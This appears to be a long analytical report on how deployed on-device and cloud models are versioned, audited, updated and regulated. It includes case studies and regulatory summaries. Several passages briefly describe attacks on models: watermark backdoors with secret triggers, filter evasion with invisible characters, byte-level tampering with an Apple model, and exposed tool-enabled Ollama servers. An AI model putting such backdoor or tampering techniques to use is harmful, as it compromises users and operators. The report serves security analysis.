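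Huang and colleagues propose that app stores add a watermark to each model so its owner can later prove theft. Their tool extracts the model from the app, rebuilds it in an editable form, and changes some weights so that a secret input produces a chosen answer. It then puts the model back into the app. This worked for 327 of 403 apps from Google Play.

The watermark is itself a backdoor, though one with a benign purpose. Adding it changes the model after the developer has tested it, so the developer would have to test and sign the new file. The experiment also showed that models in Google's TFLite format, which is supposedly read-only, can be edited.

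### Which version is on the phone?

An app's version number is a poor guide to whether its model has changed. Li and colleagues compared the hashes of models in successive releases of the same apps. Of 4,818 updated apps, 2,225 (46%) contained a changed model, and the rest had a new version number but the same model. A model can also change without a new release if the app downloads it separately.

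The models built into an operating system are harder to examine, because users cannot download them as separate apps. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) unpacked Apple's system software for phones, tablets, computers and televisions, and copied files from an older iPhone and a simulated newer one. They catalogued 1,137 model files, including many copies of the same models on different systems.

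Apple distributes these models in three ways. Some are part of the operating system and change only when it does. Others are separate, and a device downloads them when it needs them. A third mechanism supplies variants for comparison, independently of the operating system. Two iPhones with the same system version may therefore have different models.

Models with the same name sometimes have different files. Six models on Apple TV shared a name with a model on another Apple system but did not match it. Three differed only in an internal build label and had byte-for-byte identical weights. Another, PlanResolutionModel, was version 9.2.0 with 32-bit numbers on Apple TV and version 9.0.0 with 16-bit numbers elsewhere. A hash of the whole package would differ for all four. An auditor needs a separate hash of the weights to see which differences might affect the output.

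Other files had hardly changed. The older iPhone, which ran iOS 16.7, had six files for filtering text messages, and four were identical to files on the simulated phone with iOS 26.1. (Apple's version numbers jump from 18 to 26, so the gap is smaller than it looks.) The unchanged files may have needed no correction, but a fault in any of them would affect phones with both systems.

The model a filter uses also depends on the user's language and region. For Indian English and Brazilian Portuguese, it is a nine-layer network that takes the message as text. For US English, it is a 21-layer network of a different type that takes text already converted into numbers. Agyemang and colleagues tested several filters on 20 messages. The Indian English model classified all of them correctly, while the main Brazilian model got 11 right and an older Brazilian one got 17.

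Twenty messages are too few for a reliable ranking, and the Brazilian model depends on a component that the phone downloads separately. In one session the component was missing and the model did not load. Still, results from an American phone are weak evidence of how the filter behaves on a Brazilian one.

About a third of the 1,137 files contained weights that the researchers could read directly, so they could run many of the models on inputs of their choice. They wrote ten phishing messages, and three families of filter labelled eight or nine of them as "transactional", the category for messages such as receipts. The study did not check where a phone would then have placed the messages, and the filters seem designed to catch advertising, not fraud. The result still matters to users who rely on the filter for protection, and the researchers obtained it without Apple's help or anyone's private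 messages.

The researchers also found that inserting invisible characters between the letters changed the Indian-English filter's output on 13 of the 20 messages. A spammer with the same file could discover this just as easily.

They also altered a model that chooses which suggestions to show. On the simulated phone, from which they had removed Apple's security restrictions, they changed 16 bytes of the model, and its answer changed on seven of eight test inputs. They found no check of the weights when the model loaded. Restarting the phone restored the original, because Apple protects the system files with a seal that the phone checks at start-up. An attacker would therefore need deep control of the phone to alter the model, and would have to keep that control for the change to last.

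System software shows what Apple ships, but not how many people have installed it. Li and colleagues' archive likewise records each release of an app, but not how many phones still run an old one. Counting installed versions requires reports from the devices, which the vendor may receive but outsiders usually don't. On Chrome, even the websites that use the built-in model cannot read its version number.

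### Private servers open to the internet

Ollama is a free program for running open-weight language models on one's own computer. By default, it accepts requests only from that computer, but changing one setting makes it reachable from the internet, where strangers can often use it without logging in. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* (January 2026) reports that a 293-day search with the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,108 publicly reachable Ollama hosts in 130 countries.

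Far fewer hosts were available at any one time. More than a third appeared only once. About 23,000 appeared more than 100 times and accounted for 76% of all observations. If the scan identified hosts by internet address, it would also have counted a home computer again whenever its provider assigned it a new address. The figure of 23,000 is probably a better guide than the total to how many people were running a lasting service.

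Not all of these hosts were in people's homes. In one classification, 56% were on ordinary access networks, which include home connections. In another, 32% were on telecom or residential networks and 32% were with the largest cloud companies. A person can run a private model on a rented cloud machine, so "private server" describes who controls the model better than where the computer is.

Four-bit formats made up 72% of the quantisations that SentinelLABS observed, compared with 19% for 16-bit. The Q4_K_M format was on 48% of hosts. A developer's published test of the full-precision model therefore doesn't directly apply to what most of these hosts offer.

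Nearly half of the hosts advertised tool use, which lets a model request actions such as searching a database or running a program. SentinelLABS considers this the most serious risk, because an outsider might get the model to reveal files or carry out commands. But Ollama's tool-use label only means that the model can request actions. A separate program has to carry them out, and the label doesn't show whether one is connected. The figure is therefore closer to an upper limit on the number of hosts with this risk than a count of them.

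The operators were scattered across more than 4,000 networks, but they mostly used the same models. Meta's Llama ranked first, Alibaba's Qwen2 second and Google's Gemma2 third, whether SentinelLABS counted observations, hosts or days online. SentinelLABS calls this a "governance inversion". Thousands of people are responsible for running the models, but they depend on a few developers' decisions. If Meta found a dangerous fault in Llama, it could publish corrected weights, but each operator would have to install them.

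Old models may also stay on a machine after users install new ones. The average number of models per observation rose from three in March to four by the last months of the year, and SentinelLABS suggests that home machines accumulate models. The average could also have risen because different hosts were online later in the year.

The uniformity is probably real, but it may not extend beyond Ollama, the only software the scan covered. Ollama usually downloads a Q4_K_M copy unless the user asks for something else, and private servers with other software may use a wider range of formats. Q4_K_M copies can also be different files, so a fault in one would not necessarily affect another. A fault in the code that reads the format would be more serious, because it could affect all of them.

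Depending on the classification, 16 to 19% of hosts had no network label. An investigator can usually still look up which internet provider an address belongs to and ask the provider to contact the customer, although this takes time and the provider may not reply. SentinelLABS therefore slightly overstates the problem when it treats the missing labels as a sign that nobody can easily identify who is responsible.

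The scan could not find the servers that best fit the usual reasons for edge deployment, such as a hospital's Ollama server properly kept on an internal network. The operators it did find had exposed their machines, on purpose or by mistake, and may well be less careful than average. SentinelLABS belongs to a company that sells security products, so it has an interest in making the problem look large, but it does report the small persistent core alongside the headline number.

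### What researchers study and what they leave out

The review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, published in May 2026, shows which problems with on-device models have received attention. Of its 71 papers, 10 are earlier surveys, 17 present attacks and 44 present defences. The review sorts them by the type of attack, as follows. (The defence papers add up to 43, one fewer than the stated total.)

| Type of attack | Attack papers | Defence papers |
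|---|---|---|
| Altering inputs to cause wrong answers | 6 | 0 |
| Stealing the model | 4 | 27 |
| Exposing private data | 2 | 10 |
| Tampering with the model or its surroundings | 2 | 3 |
| Measuring or interfering with the hardware | 2 | 3 |
| Draining the battery or overloading the device | 1 | 0 |

Theft is the subject of about a quarter of the attack papers and 61% of the defence papers. Altered inputs are the most common subject among the attack papers, but none of the defence papers addresses them. Theft mainly harms the developer, while a wrong answer can harm the user, so the defences favour the developer.

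The two zeros are better evidence of a gap in work on phones and small devices than of a gap in the field as a whole. Researchers have worked for years on making models less sensitive to altered inputs, but mostly without a particular device in mind. The review searched one database for papers that mentioned on-device or edge inference, or a similar term. Its list of defence terms included "trusted execution", "obfuscation" and "differential privacy", but not "robustness", so the search could easily have missed a paper on training a more robust image classifier.

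The small number of papers on tampering is also a concern. In one attack study, researchers altered how apps prepared pictures for their models but left the models, and therefore their hashes, unchanged. The attack worked on about 82% of 320 apps.

Many defences against theft hide or scramble the weights, which would also make it harder for outsiders to run a test like the one on Apple's message filters. Developers could still allow audits by giving auditors access under contract, or by letting them submit inputs to the model on a test device. Either arrangement would require the developer's cooperation, which auditors don't need when they can read the weights themselves.

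### Learning about errors when the data stays on the device

When data stays on users' devices, a developer may first learn of a model's mistakes from complaints. Li and colleagues collected Google Play reviews that mentioned AI techniques and found that 32% were negative. Inaccurate results were the most common cause, accounting for 23% of the negative reviews. One user complained that an app mistook a hamburger for a hot dog.

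Reviews are a poor way to measure accuracy, however. The search found only reviews that used technical terms, and some of the apps were demonstrations for people learning about machine learning. More importantly, users can complain only about mistakes they notice. They can easily tell when an app mislabels a hamburger, but a pharmacist who scans a pill because it is hard to identify may not notice a wrong answer.

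The scanner company could ask pharmacists to check a random sample of answers against the packaging, and collect only the number of checks and mistakes. The photographs would stay in the pharmacy. If the true error rate is about 0.5%, the company needs about 19,000 checks to measure it to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence. If each of the 90,000 scanners that have confirmed the update contributes one check a week, that takes less than two days.

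For a configuration that exists on only 100 scanners, the same measurement would take nearly four years. The company can still look for higher error rates in that group. If 300 checks over three weeks reveal no mistakes, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. To detect smaller error rates, it has to test those scanners on stored photographs, which may show cleaner pills than the ones pharmacists see.

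Some pharmacies may not want to report even the number of mistakes. Randomised response gives them some protection. Once a month, each scanner reports whether its pharmacist found a mistake, but there is a 50% chance that it sends a random "yes" or "no" instead of the true answer. A single "yes" therefore doesn't prove that there was a mistake. If 4% of scanners had one, about 27% will report "yes", and the company can work backwards from 27% to 4%.

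The protection makes the estimate much less precise. With 10,000 scanners, the margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.4 if every scanner sent its true answer. To get back to 0.4, the company would need about 205,000 scanners, twice as many as it has sold. For the configuration installed on 100 scanners, the margin would be about 17 points, so the company could miss even a serious fault unless those pharmacies agreed to report their mistakes openly.

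## Case reports: failed updates, recalls and unnoticed changes in cloud services

Surveys of apps and servers show which models people run, but not how developers find a fault or how long they take to remove it. The best evidence on both comes from accounts that companies and regulators publish after something goes wrong. Five such accounts, published between 2023 and 2026, cover a security program, two fleets of cars and two cloud language models.

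### CrowdStrike: a faulty file on 8.5 million computers

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a small file to Windows computers that run its Falcon sensor, a program that looks for signs of an attack. Many crashed, restarted and crashed again. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's estimate of about 8.5 million affected devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, and reports serious disruption at hospitals and airlines.

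CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) calls the file a "content configuration update", and SC Media UK explains that the sensor reads such files with an engine that matches text patterns. Although the file was not a machine-learning model, the case is relevant to models because a developer who sends new weights or settings to a fleet also relies on a program on each device to read them correctly.

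The file held rules for recognising a certain kind of attack. Each rule could refer to 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Earlier rules had accepted any value in the 21st field, so the sensor never needed to read it. When one of the new rules checked that field, the sensor tried to read an input that did not exist. Because the sensor runs deep inside Windows, its failure stopped the whole computer. CrowdStrike's program for checking such files before release also expected 21 inputs and passed the file.

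A signature could not have prevented the crash, because the file was genuine. A staged rollout probably would have limited the crash to a few computers, since the fault appeared immediately. CrowdStrike already staged updates to the sensor and let customers stay a version behind. But it sent the rule files to everyone at once, so even customers who had chosen an older sensor received the faulty file.

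CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected only the computers that had not yet loaded it. Computers that crashed at every start often could not download a repair, so somebody had to start each one in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of Windows sensors were online again after five days and about 99% after ten. The number of sensors online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so 99% is close to a full recovery. But these percentages cover all Windows sensors, including those on computers that never crashed, so they don't show how many of the 8.5 million affected computers still needed repair.

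CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) explains that on 25 July the company added a check to stop the sensor from reading past the inputs it has. Computers running Linux or macOS don't use Channel File 291 and kept working.

### Waymo: driverless cars and school buses

Waymo, a sister company of Google, operates driverless taxis. The models run on the cars, but Waymo owns every car and can update it without asking anyone, so its fleet is an unusually favourable case of edge deployment.

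In many US states, including Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such buses but set off again too early. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The software already had a feature that kept cars from blocking buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. After this change, the software sometimes classified the car as being in the school bus's way and moved it. According to Waymo, the older feature had never caused this on its own, so testing either part alone could have missed the fault.

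Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the company deployed the release widely. Engineers identified the cause in October, and a safety committee approved a fix on 30 October. Waymo installed the fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, before filing the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 police citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

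Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). School districts' own counts fit Waymo's account less well. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. By January Austin had recorded 23, some of them after the recall, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025. That starting date suggests that some of the nine happened before 20 August, in which case the August release cannot explain them all.

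A later incident had a cause that an update to the driving software might not remove. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus. How the car behaved depended partly on the assistant's answer, so testing the car's software alone would not have covered the whole configuration.

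In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall's remedy had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

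The fact that most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after Waymo's fix is weaker evidence against the fix than it sounds. The faulty release was on the road for at most three months before Waymo finished replacing it, and almost a year passed between then and the query. If NHTSA counted over the whole time and the incidents were split evenly between the two periods, the daily rate would have fallen by about three-quarters. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs to know how often Waymo's cars met stopped school buses in each period. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that even the total number of incidents is hidden from the public. Still, incidents after a completed fix mean that the fix did not cover every way in which a car could pass a bus.

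In June 2026 Waymo issued another recall, covering 3,871 driving systems that might enter a closed motorway construction zone and continue at speed. The remedy was still in development, but Waymo had restricted the cars' operation in the meantime (NHTSA, 2026).

### Tesla: two million cars and a disputed remedy

Tesla's customers own their cars, which makes updates harder to complete. In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 US cars with Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. The stated defect was that Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse. The problem was therefore in the software around the driving model, not necessarily in the model. In an investigation that began in 2021, NHTSA had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part.

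Tesla sent the remedy over the air. It included stricter checks of the driver's attention, larger warnings and a one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. Cars with a cabin camera and newer computers got it first, according to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists how many cars had the remedy in each quarter:

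| Quarter | Cars with the remedy | Share of the recall |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2024 | 1,821,966 | 89.7% |
| April to June 2024 | 1,917,593 | 94.4% |
| July to September 2024 | 1,982,431 | 97.6% |
| October to December 2024 | 1,993,517 | 98.1% |
| October to December 2025 | 2,007,492 | 98.8% |

Two years after the recall, 23,728 cars still lacked the update, and only 1,858 had received it in the previous three months. At that rate, updating the rest would take more than three years. Some of them may no longer exist, though. Tesla reported no cars as scrapped, stolen or exported, which is hard to believe for a recall of two million cars, some of them built in 2012.

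NHTSA also doubted whether the update worked in the cars that had it, and opened a recall query in April 2024. *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) gives NHTSA's reasons. Twenty cars had crashed with the remedy installed. NHTSA's test centre covered the cabin camera and could find no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The remedy also included a simpler way to switch Autopilot on, meant to reduce confusion about whether it was active, but this option was off by default in cars already on the road. Drivers could turn the option on and off again, even while driving.

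These were concerns at the start of an inquiry, not findings. It is also hard to judge from twenty crashes among about two million cars whether the remedy reduced the risk. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy, which would allow a proper comparison. The quarterly reports, by contrast, count a car as remedied once it has the software, even if its driver has never switched on the optional part.

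### Anthropic: three faults behind unchanged model names

In August and September 2025, many users of Anthropic's cloud service got worse answers than usual from its Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this to three faults in the infrastructure that ran the models. Checking the model weights would not have revealed any of them.

On 5 August, Anthropic began sending about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. A routine change to traffic distribution on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Because the system tended to keep each user on the same server, some people got poor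 answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

From 25 August, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A few answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The remaining fault appeared because engineers had repaired an older one. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable next token. Parts of the calculation ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, and they could disagree about which token ranked highest. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding an error in a fast, approximate method of ranking tokens. This method sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and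 model configurations, and the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic reversed the change for the model Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, and later switched to an exact ranking. (Karvonen and colleagues attribute the stray Thai and Chinese characters to the loss of likely tokens, but Anthropic describes them as separate faults.)

Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their complaints from the usual ones, and it began to investigate only late in the month. It normally runs benchmarks and tries a change on a small group before releasing it widely, but its evaluations missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also restricted which conversations engineers could read, so Anthropic had some of the same difficulty as a developer whose users keep their data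 on their own phones. Anthropic had no continuous test of answer quality on the servers its customers were using, and it has said it will run one.

Anthropic also had several configurations to check, because it runs Claude on three families of chips, from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and sells access through its own service and those of Amazon and Google. The routing fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's. The other two faults affected neither service. A customer who tested Sonnet 4 through Amazon would probably have found nothing wrong, as would an engineer who tested a pill scanner with a different chip from the one in the complaint.

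### Kimi K2: one set of weights, many hosts

Anthropic could correct its own servers, but the developer of an open-weight model does not control the companies that host it. In 2025 Moonshot AI compared hosts of its Kimi K2 model by sending them the same requests and recording when the model tried to call a tool. Karvonen and colleagues report that some hosts reached only 61 to 72% similarity to the reference.

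This doesn't mean that 28 to 39% of those hosts' answers were wrong. Karvonen and colleagues describe the measure as "coarse statistics" about tool calls, and such statistics depend heavily on how the test counts. If the official service and a host each call a tool on 100 requests, but only 60 of those requests are the same, the totals match even though the host agrees with only 60% of the official calls.

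A later version of the test, which EvalScope documents, compares the decisions request by request. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of the host's calls that match official ones with the share of official calls that the host also makes. In the example, both shares are 60%, and so is the F1 score. Scores from this later version may not be comparable with the 2025 figures.

Low similarity is not evidence of cheating, because the genuine weights reached an F1 score of only 83.6% even after vLLM's engineer had repaired the prompt template.

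In late 2025 Moonshot AI admitted in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* that customers had "no easy way to check" for such differences. The company's remedies depend on the hosts' cooperation. It now gives hosts early access to new models so they can test their systems before release, works with the makers of the main runtimes to fix faults at the source, and promises a public ranking of hosts. On its own service, it enforces the correct decoding settings. Nobody has published how many users the poorly performing hosts served or how long each took to improve.

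### Is a central service easier to control?

| Case | Finding the fault | Applying the correction | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Immediate, because computers crashed | File withdrawn in 78 minutes, about 99% of sensors online after 10 days | Repairs by hand |
| Waymo, school buses | 6 to 10 weeks from the release date to the cause | 12 days for all 3,067 vehicles | More incidents, and an inquiry a year later |
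| Tesla | More than 2 years of investigation before the recall | 89.7% in the first quarterly report, 98.8% after 2 years | 23,728 cars and doubts about the remedy |
| Anthropic, routing | About 3 weeks before the investigation began | 14 days for all platforms | No known cases |
| Kimi K2 | Found by outside tests, delay unknown | Up to each host | Differences still widespread in 2026 |

The cases support the usual claim on one point. Once Anthropic knew which change had caused a fault, it could reverse that change for every user of its own service without customers installing anything. Tesla could not do this for its last 23,728 cars, and CrowdStrike could not do it for computers that would not start.

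These cases do not show that faults are easier to find in the cloud. CrowdStrike's fault was obvious because it stopped the computer, while Anthropic's faults only sometimes made answers worse. Finding the cause also took much of the time. IBM's rule of thumb that changing a model in the cloud takes seconds to hours covers only the switch itself, not the weeks before anyone knows it is needed.

Even the correction was not always faster. Anthropic's repair of the routing fault took 14 days to reach all three platforms, while Waymo updated its cars in 12. Both companies may have chosen to go slowly, so these figures don't show how fast either could have been. But they suggest that ownership matters at least as much as location. Waymo and Tesla both run models on cars, and Waymo, which owns its cars, reached all of them within two weeks. More than 200,000 Tesla cars still lacked the remedy in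 the first quarterly report. (Tesla's task was much larger, with two million cars and several generations of hardware.)

Central control also spreads faults. If a cloud service has a single configuration, a bad change can affect every user from the next request, and no user has an older copy to fall back on. Anthropic's faults never reached everyone, partly because the software differed between chips and sales channels. That variety made the faults harder to diagnose, but it also protected many customers. Computers running Linux or macOS avoided the CrowdStrike crash for a similar reason.

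The computers running CrowdStrike's software were spread across thousands of organisations, but CrowdStrike could update them all at once. The fault therefore spread as quickly as it would have in a cloud service, but the repair was slow, as repairs often are at the edge. Staged rollouts and automatic recovery on the device are especially important when one company can update a whole fleet simultaneously.

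### Failures that nobody reports

These cases became public because the failure was obvious, a regulator required a filing, or a company decided to explain itself. Anthropic says it doesn't usually share this much technical detail. If a host serves a badly configured model for a month and then quietly corrects it, there may be no record. Successful updates rarely produce reports either, so nobody can tell from these cases what share of updates fail or whether cloud updates fail more often than edge updates.

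Outsiders also learn more about a system's failures when they monitor it themselves. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing cars, so the school district could contradict Waymo's account of the fix. A city without such cameras would have counted fewer incidents even if the cars behaved the same way. No equivalent monitoring exists for a chat service that gives slightly worse answers.

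The published cases probably make detection look faster than it is, because they leave out faults that nobody has found yet. The companies also wrote most of the chronologies themselves. Waymo's "first known event", for example, is the first one Waymo found, and the delay was longer if an earlier one occurred.

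## Rules and standards: how regulators control changes to deployed models

US carmakers certify their own vehicles, so Waymo did not need permission to install the software release that made some of its cars drive past stopped school buses. In Europe, Japan and many other places, a government authority must approve each type of car before the manufacturer can sell it. An update can change the features that the authority tested, so regulators there have had to decide which updates a manufacturer may install without new approval and what records it must keep. Regulators of medical devices and other digital products face the same questions.

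### Vehicles: an audited update system

The main international rule for cars is UN Regulation No. 156 (R156), which came into force on 22 January 2021 (UNECE, *UN Regulation No 156*, 2021). According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the British approval authority VCA, R156 has applied to all new types of car in the EU since July 2024. Since 7 July 2026, it has also covered newly built cars of older types there if the manufacturer updates their approved features after sale.

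R156 works mainly by audit. The manufacturer shows the authority its software update management system, the procedures it uses to prepare, check, deliver and record updates. It also signs a declaration that these processes "are installed and will be maintained". The authority then tests a vehicle to check that the documented measures are in place. The authority's certificate lasts up to three years, but vehicle types it has already approved stay approved when the certificate expires.

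Under the UN (2021) rules, the manufacturer must also assess every update before releasing it. It identifies the cars that should receive the update and checks that the update suits their last known hardware and software. It then works out which other systems depend on the updated one, whether the update adds or changes any function, and whether the original test results still cover the car. If the change affects the approval, the manufacturer must apply for an extension or a new approval. Otherwise it can release the update and keep a record of its reasoning.

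Such an assessment might have helped with Waymo's school-bus fault, which arose only when new prediction software interacted with an older feature. Engineers who had to list the systems that depended on the new software would have had a reason to test the two together. They could still have missed the fault, because R156 requires a process for finding dependencies but cannot ensure that the process finds them all.

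### The software identification number

R156 links a car's software to its approval through an identifier called the RXSWIN. Each identifier includes the number of another UN regulation, so RX79SWIN identifies the software relevant to Regulation No. 79, on steering. Anyone with a suitable reader can get the identifier from the car's diagnostic port. For each identifier, the manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions it covers, with data for checking that the files are intact.

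The number is less precise than a hash because a manufacturer has to change it only when new software leads to an extended or new approval. If a carmaker retrains its lane-keeping model and concludes that the approval still covers it, cars with the old and new models will show the same number, and an inspector will need the individual software versions to tell them apart. The register's checking data may also be simple checksums, which detect accidental damage but do not protect against deliberate changes.

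The original regulation let manufacturers declare software versions to the authority instead of storing an RXSWIN in the car. The UN's vehicle forum adopted a revision in November 2025 by 42 votes to none, according to *UN R156*, an entry in GlobalAutoRegs' online catalogue of vehicle regulations. Under the interpretation in a task-force paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the revision requires an RXSWIN for every approval that an update assessment covers, unless the manufacturer plans no updates for that system.

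A further proposal would write software identification into 13 UN regulations, including those on braking, steering and automated lane-keeping. It was still under review in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026). OICA, the carmakers' international association, doubted that repeating the rules in each regulation would add anything and warned of circular references to R156. According to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026), France replied that the forum had asked for the change. That reply doesn't address the objection, but the proposal would let a later inspector see which version had passed, because the manufacturer would have to tell the test laboratory which hardware and software influence the result, and the test report would include that information.

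Evidence on how well R156 works comes mostly from disputes among the authorities that apply it. In March 2026, Germany reported a case in which one authority had certified a manufacturer's update system and another had approved its vehicles, which caused problems with assessment and enforcement. Germany proposed that one authority do both. The UK objected that an update system covers a manufacturer's whole organisation, so the rule would have large consequences for companies that use several authorities. The UK suggested that the authorities exchange information instead. GlobalAutoRegs lists a joint proposal in May from both countries and three others, and the experts were still reviewing the question in September.

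Zastrow (2021), in slides for the carmaker Stellantis, pointed out that national laws also had to allow updates that affect the approval of cars already registered. In November 2025 the UN's experts were still planning a numbering system for approvals that change with software. R156 does not require authorities to publish their audits, so outsiders cannot tell how often manufacturers fail them or whether certified companies release fewer faulty updates.

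### Medical devices: changes agreed in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a software change could significantly alter the device's safety or effectiveness, as McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. A company that wants to retrain its model every few months would therefore have to keep applying. A predetermined change control plan avoids this because the company describes future changes when it first applies, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device.

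Congress gave predetermined change control plans a legal basis in 2022. The FDA published final guidance in December 2024, and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August. The guidance is advisory, but a company that departs from its authorised plan loses the plan's legal protection.

Under the Federal Register notice (2024), a plan should describe the intended changes, set out the methods for developing, testing and installing them, and assess their effects. Mondaq's *FDA's Final Guidance Provides Practical Approach for AI-Enabled Devices Implementing Post-Market Modifications* adds that the modification protocol, which sets out these methods, must cover data management, retraining, performance tests and update procedures for each change. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks, including effects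 on the rest of the device.

The FDA's 2019 discussion paper on the idea describes an imaginary app that analyses smartphone photographs of skin lesions and gives a dermatologist information about them. The authorised plan allows the company to extend the app to similar cameras if they pass specified tests. The company tests the app on two more smartphones, finds that it performs as required on both, records the results and releases the update without another review.

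The company then wants to offer the app directly to patients, who would photograph their own skin and get advice on whether to see a dermatologist. This change needs a new review even if the model is the same, because the plan did not cover the risks of patients using the app without a doctor. A patient might take a poor photograph, or stay at home after a falsely reassuring answer.

A protocol that tests only whether each new phone meets a minimum accuracy would miss most of the instability that Cidon and colleagues measured, so it should also compare the phones' predictions on each image.

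Repeated attempts can also weaken a test. Suppose an inadequate model has a 5% chance of passing. If the company trains ten such models and tests each on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The protocol should therefore limit the number of attempts or make the standard stricter with each one. Reusing the same test photographs would create a different problem, since the company could gradually fit its model to them.

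A plan for the pill scanners could permit retraining on photographs of worn pills but require a new review before the scanners could recommend doses. The FDA also expects a company to say whether a change will be the same on every device or differ between sites. A plan for one shared model would not cover 100,000 scanners that each learn from their own pharmacy's pills.

A plan can include only changes that the manufacturer foresees, so it is of little use for an unexpected improvement. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, finds that the final guidance hardly altered the kinds of change that qualify, although the guidance's title now covers AI in general instead of only machine learning. A critic could also object that plans let companies approve their own updates. The FDA answers that it has reviewed the tests beforehand and can inspect the records later. Those records are usually not public,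 so outsiders cannot easily check whether devices updated under a plan are as safe as those that went back for review.

### The Cyber Resilience Act: vulnerabilities and updates

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most connected hardware and software sold in the EU, but not medical devices and approved cars, which have their own rules. According to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, manufacturers have had to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026, and the full product requirements apply from December 2027.

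From then on, a manufacturer must deal with vulnerabilities throughout a product's support period and provide free security updates. The period is normally at least five years and should reflect how long customers can expect to use the product. NCSC Ireland describes the duty as lasting for the "full operational lifecycle", which is longer than the Act requires if a customer keeps a device after its support ends. Where suitable, devices must install security updates automatically by default, but users must be able to postpone them or opt out.

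Manufacturers must also separate security updates from new features where technically feasible, so that users don't have to accept unwanted changes to stay safe. This is simple when a programmer corrects one line of code, but retraining a model to remove a backdoor may also change thousands of unrelated answers. The manufacturer should therefore test the retrained model as it would any new model.

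The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains that manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, as well as severe incidents that affect a product's security. Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) allows 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a fuller notification. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. According to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, the reporting duty starts later for open-source stewards, which are organisations that support open software without selling it.

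An ordinary mistake by a model, such as a connected camera mistaking a cat for a burglar, does not trigger these reports, because nobody has exploited a vulnerability. But if a burglar switches off the alarm with a pattern that activates a hidden backdoor, the manufacturer probably has to report it within a day of finding out. Reports under the Act can therefore reveal attacks on models but not gradual losses of accuracy.

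Some cloud models are also covered. If the camera sends its pictures to a model that the manufacturer designed for it, and the camera cannot recognise intruders without that model, the cloud service counts as part of the product. A chatbot that people use only through a website is generally not covered.

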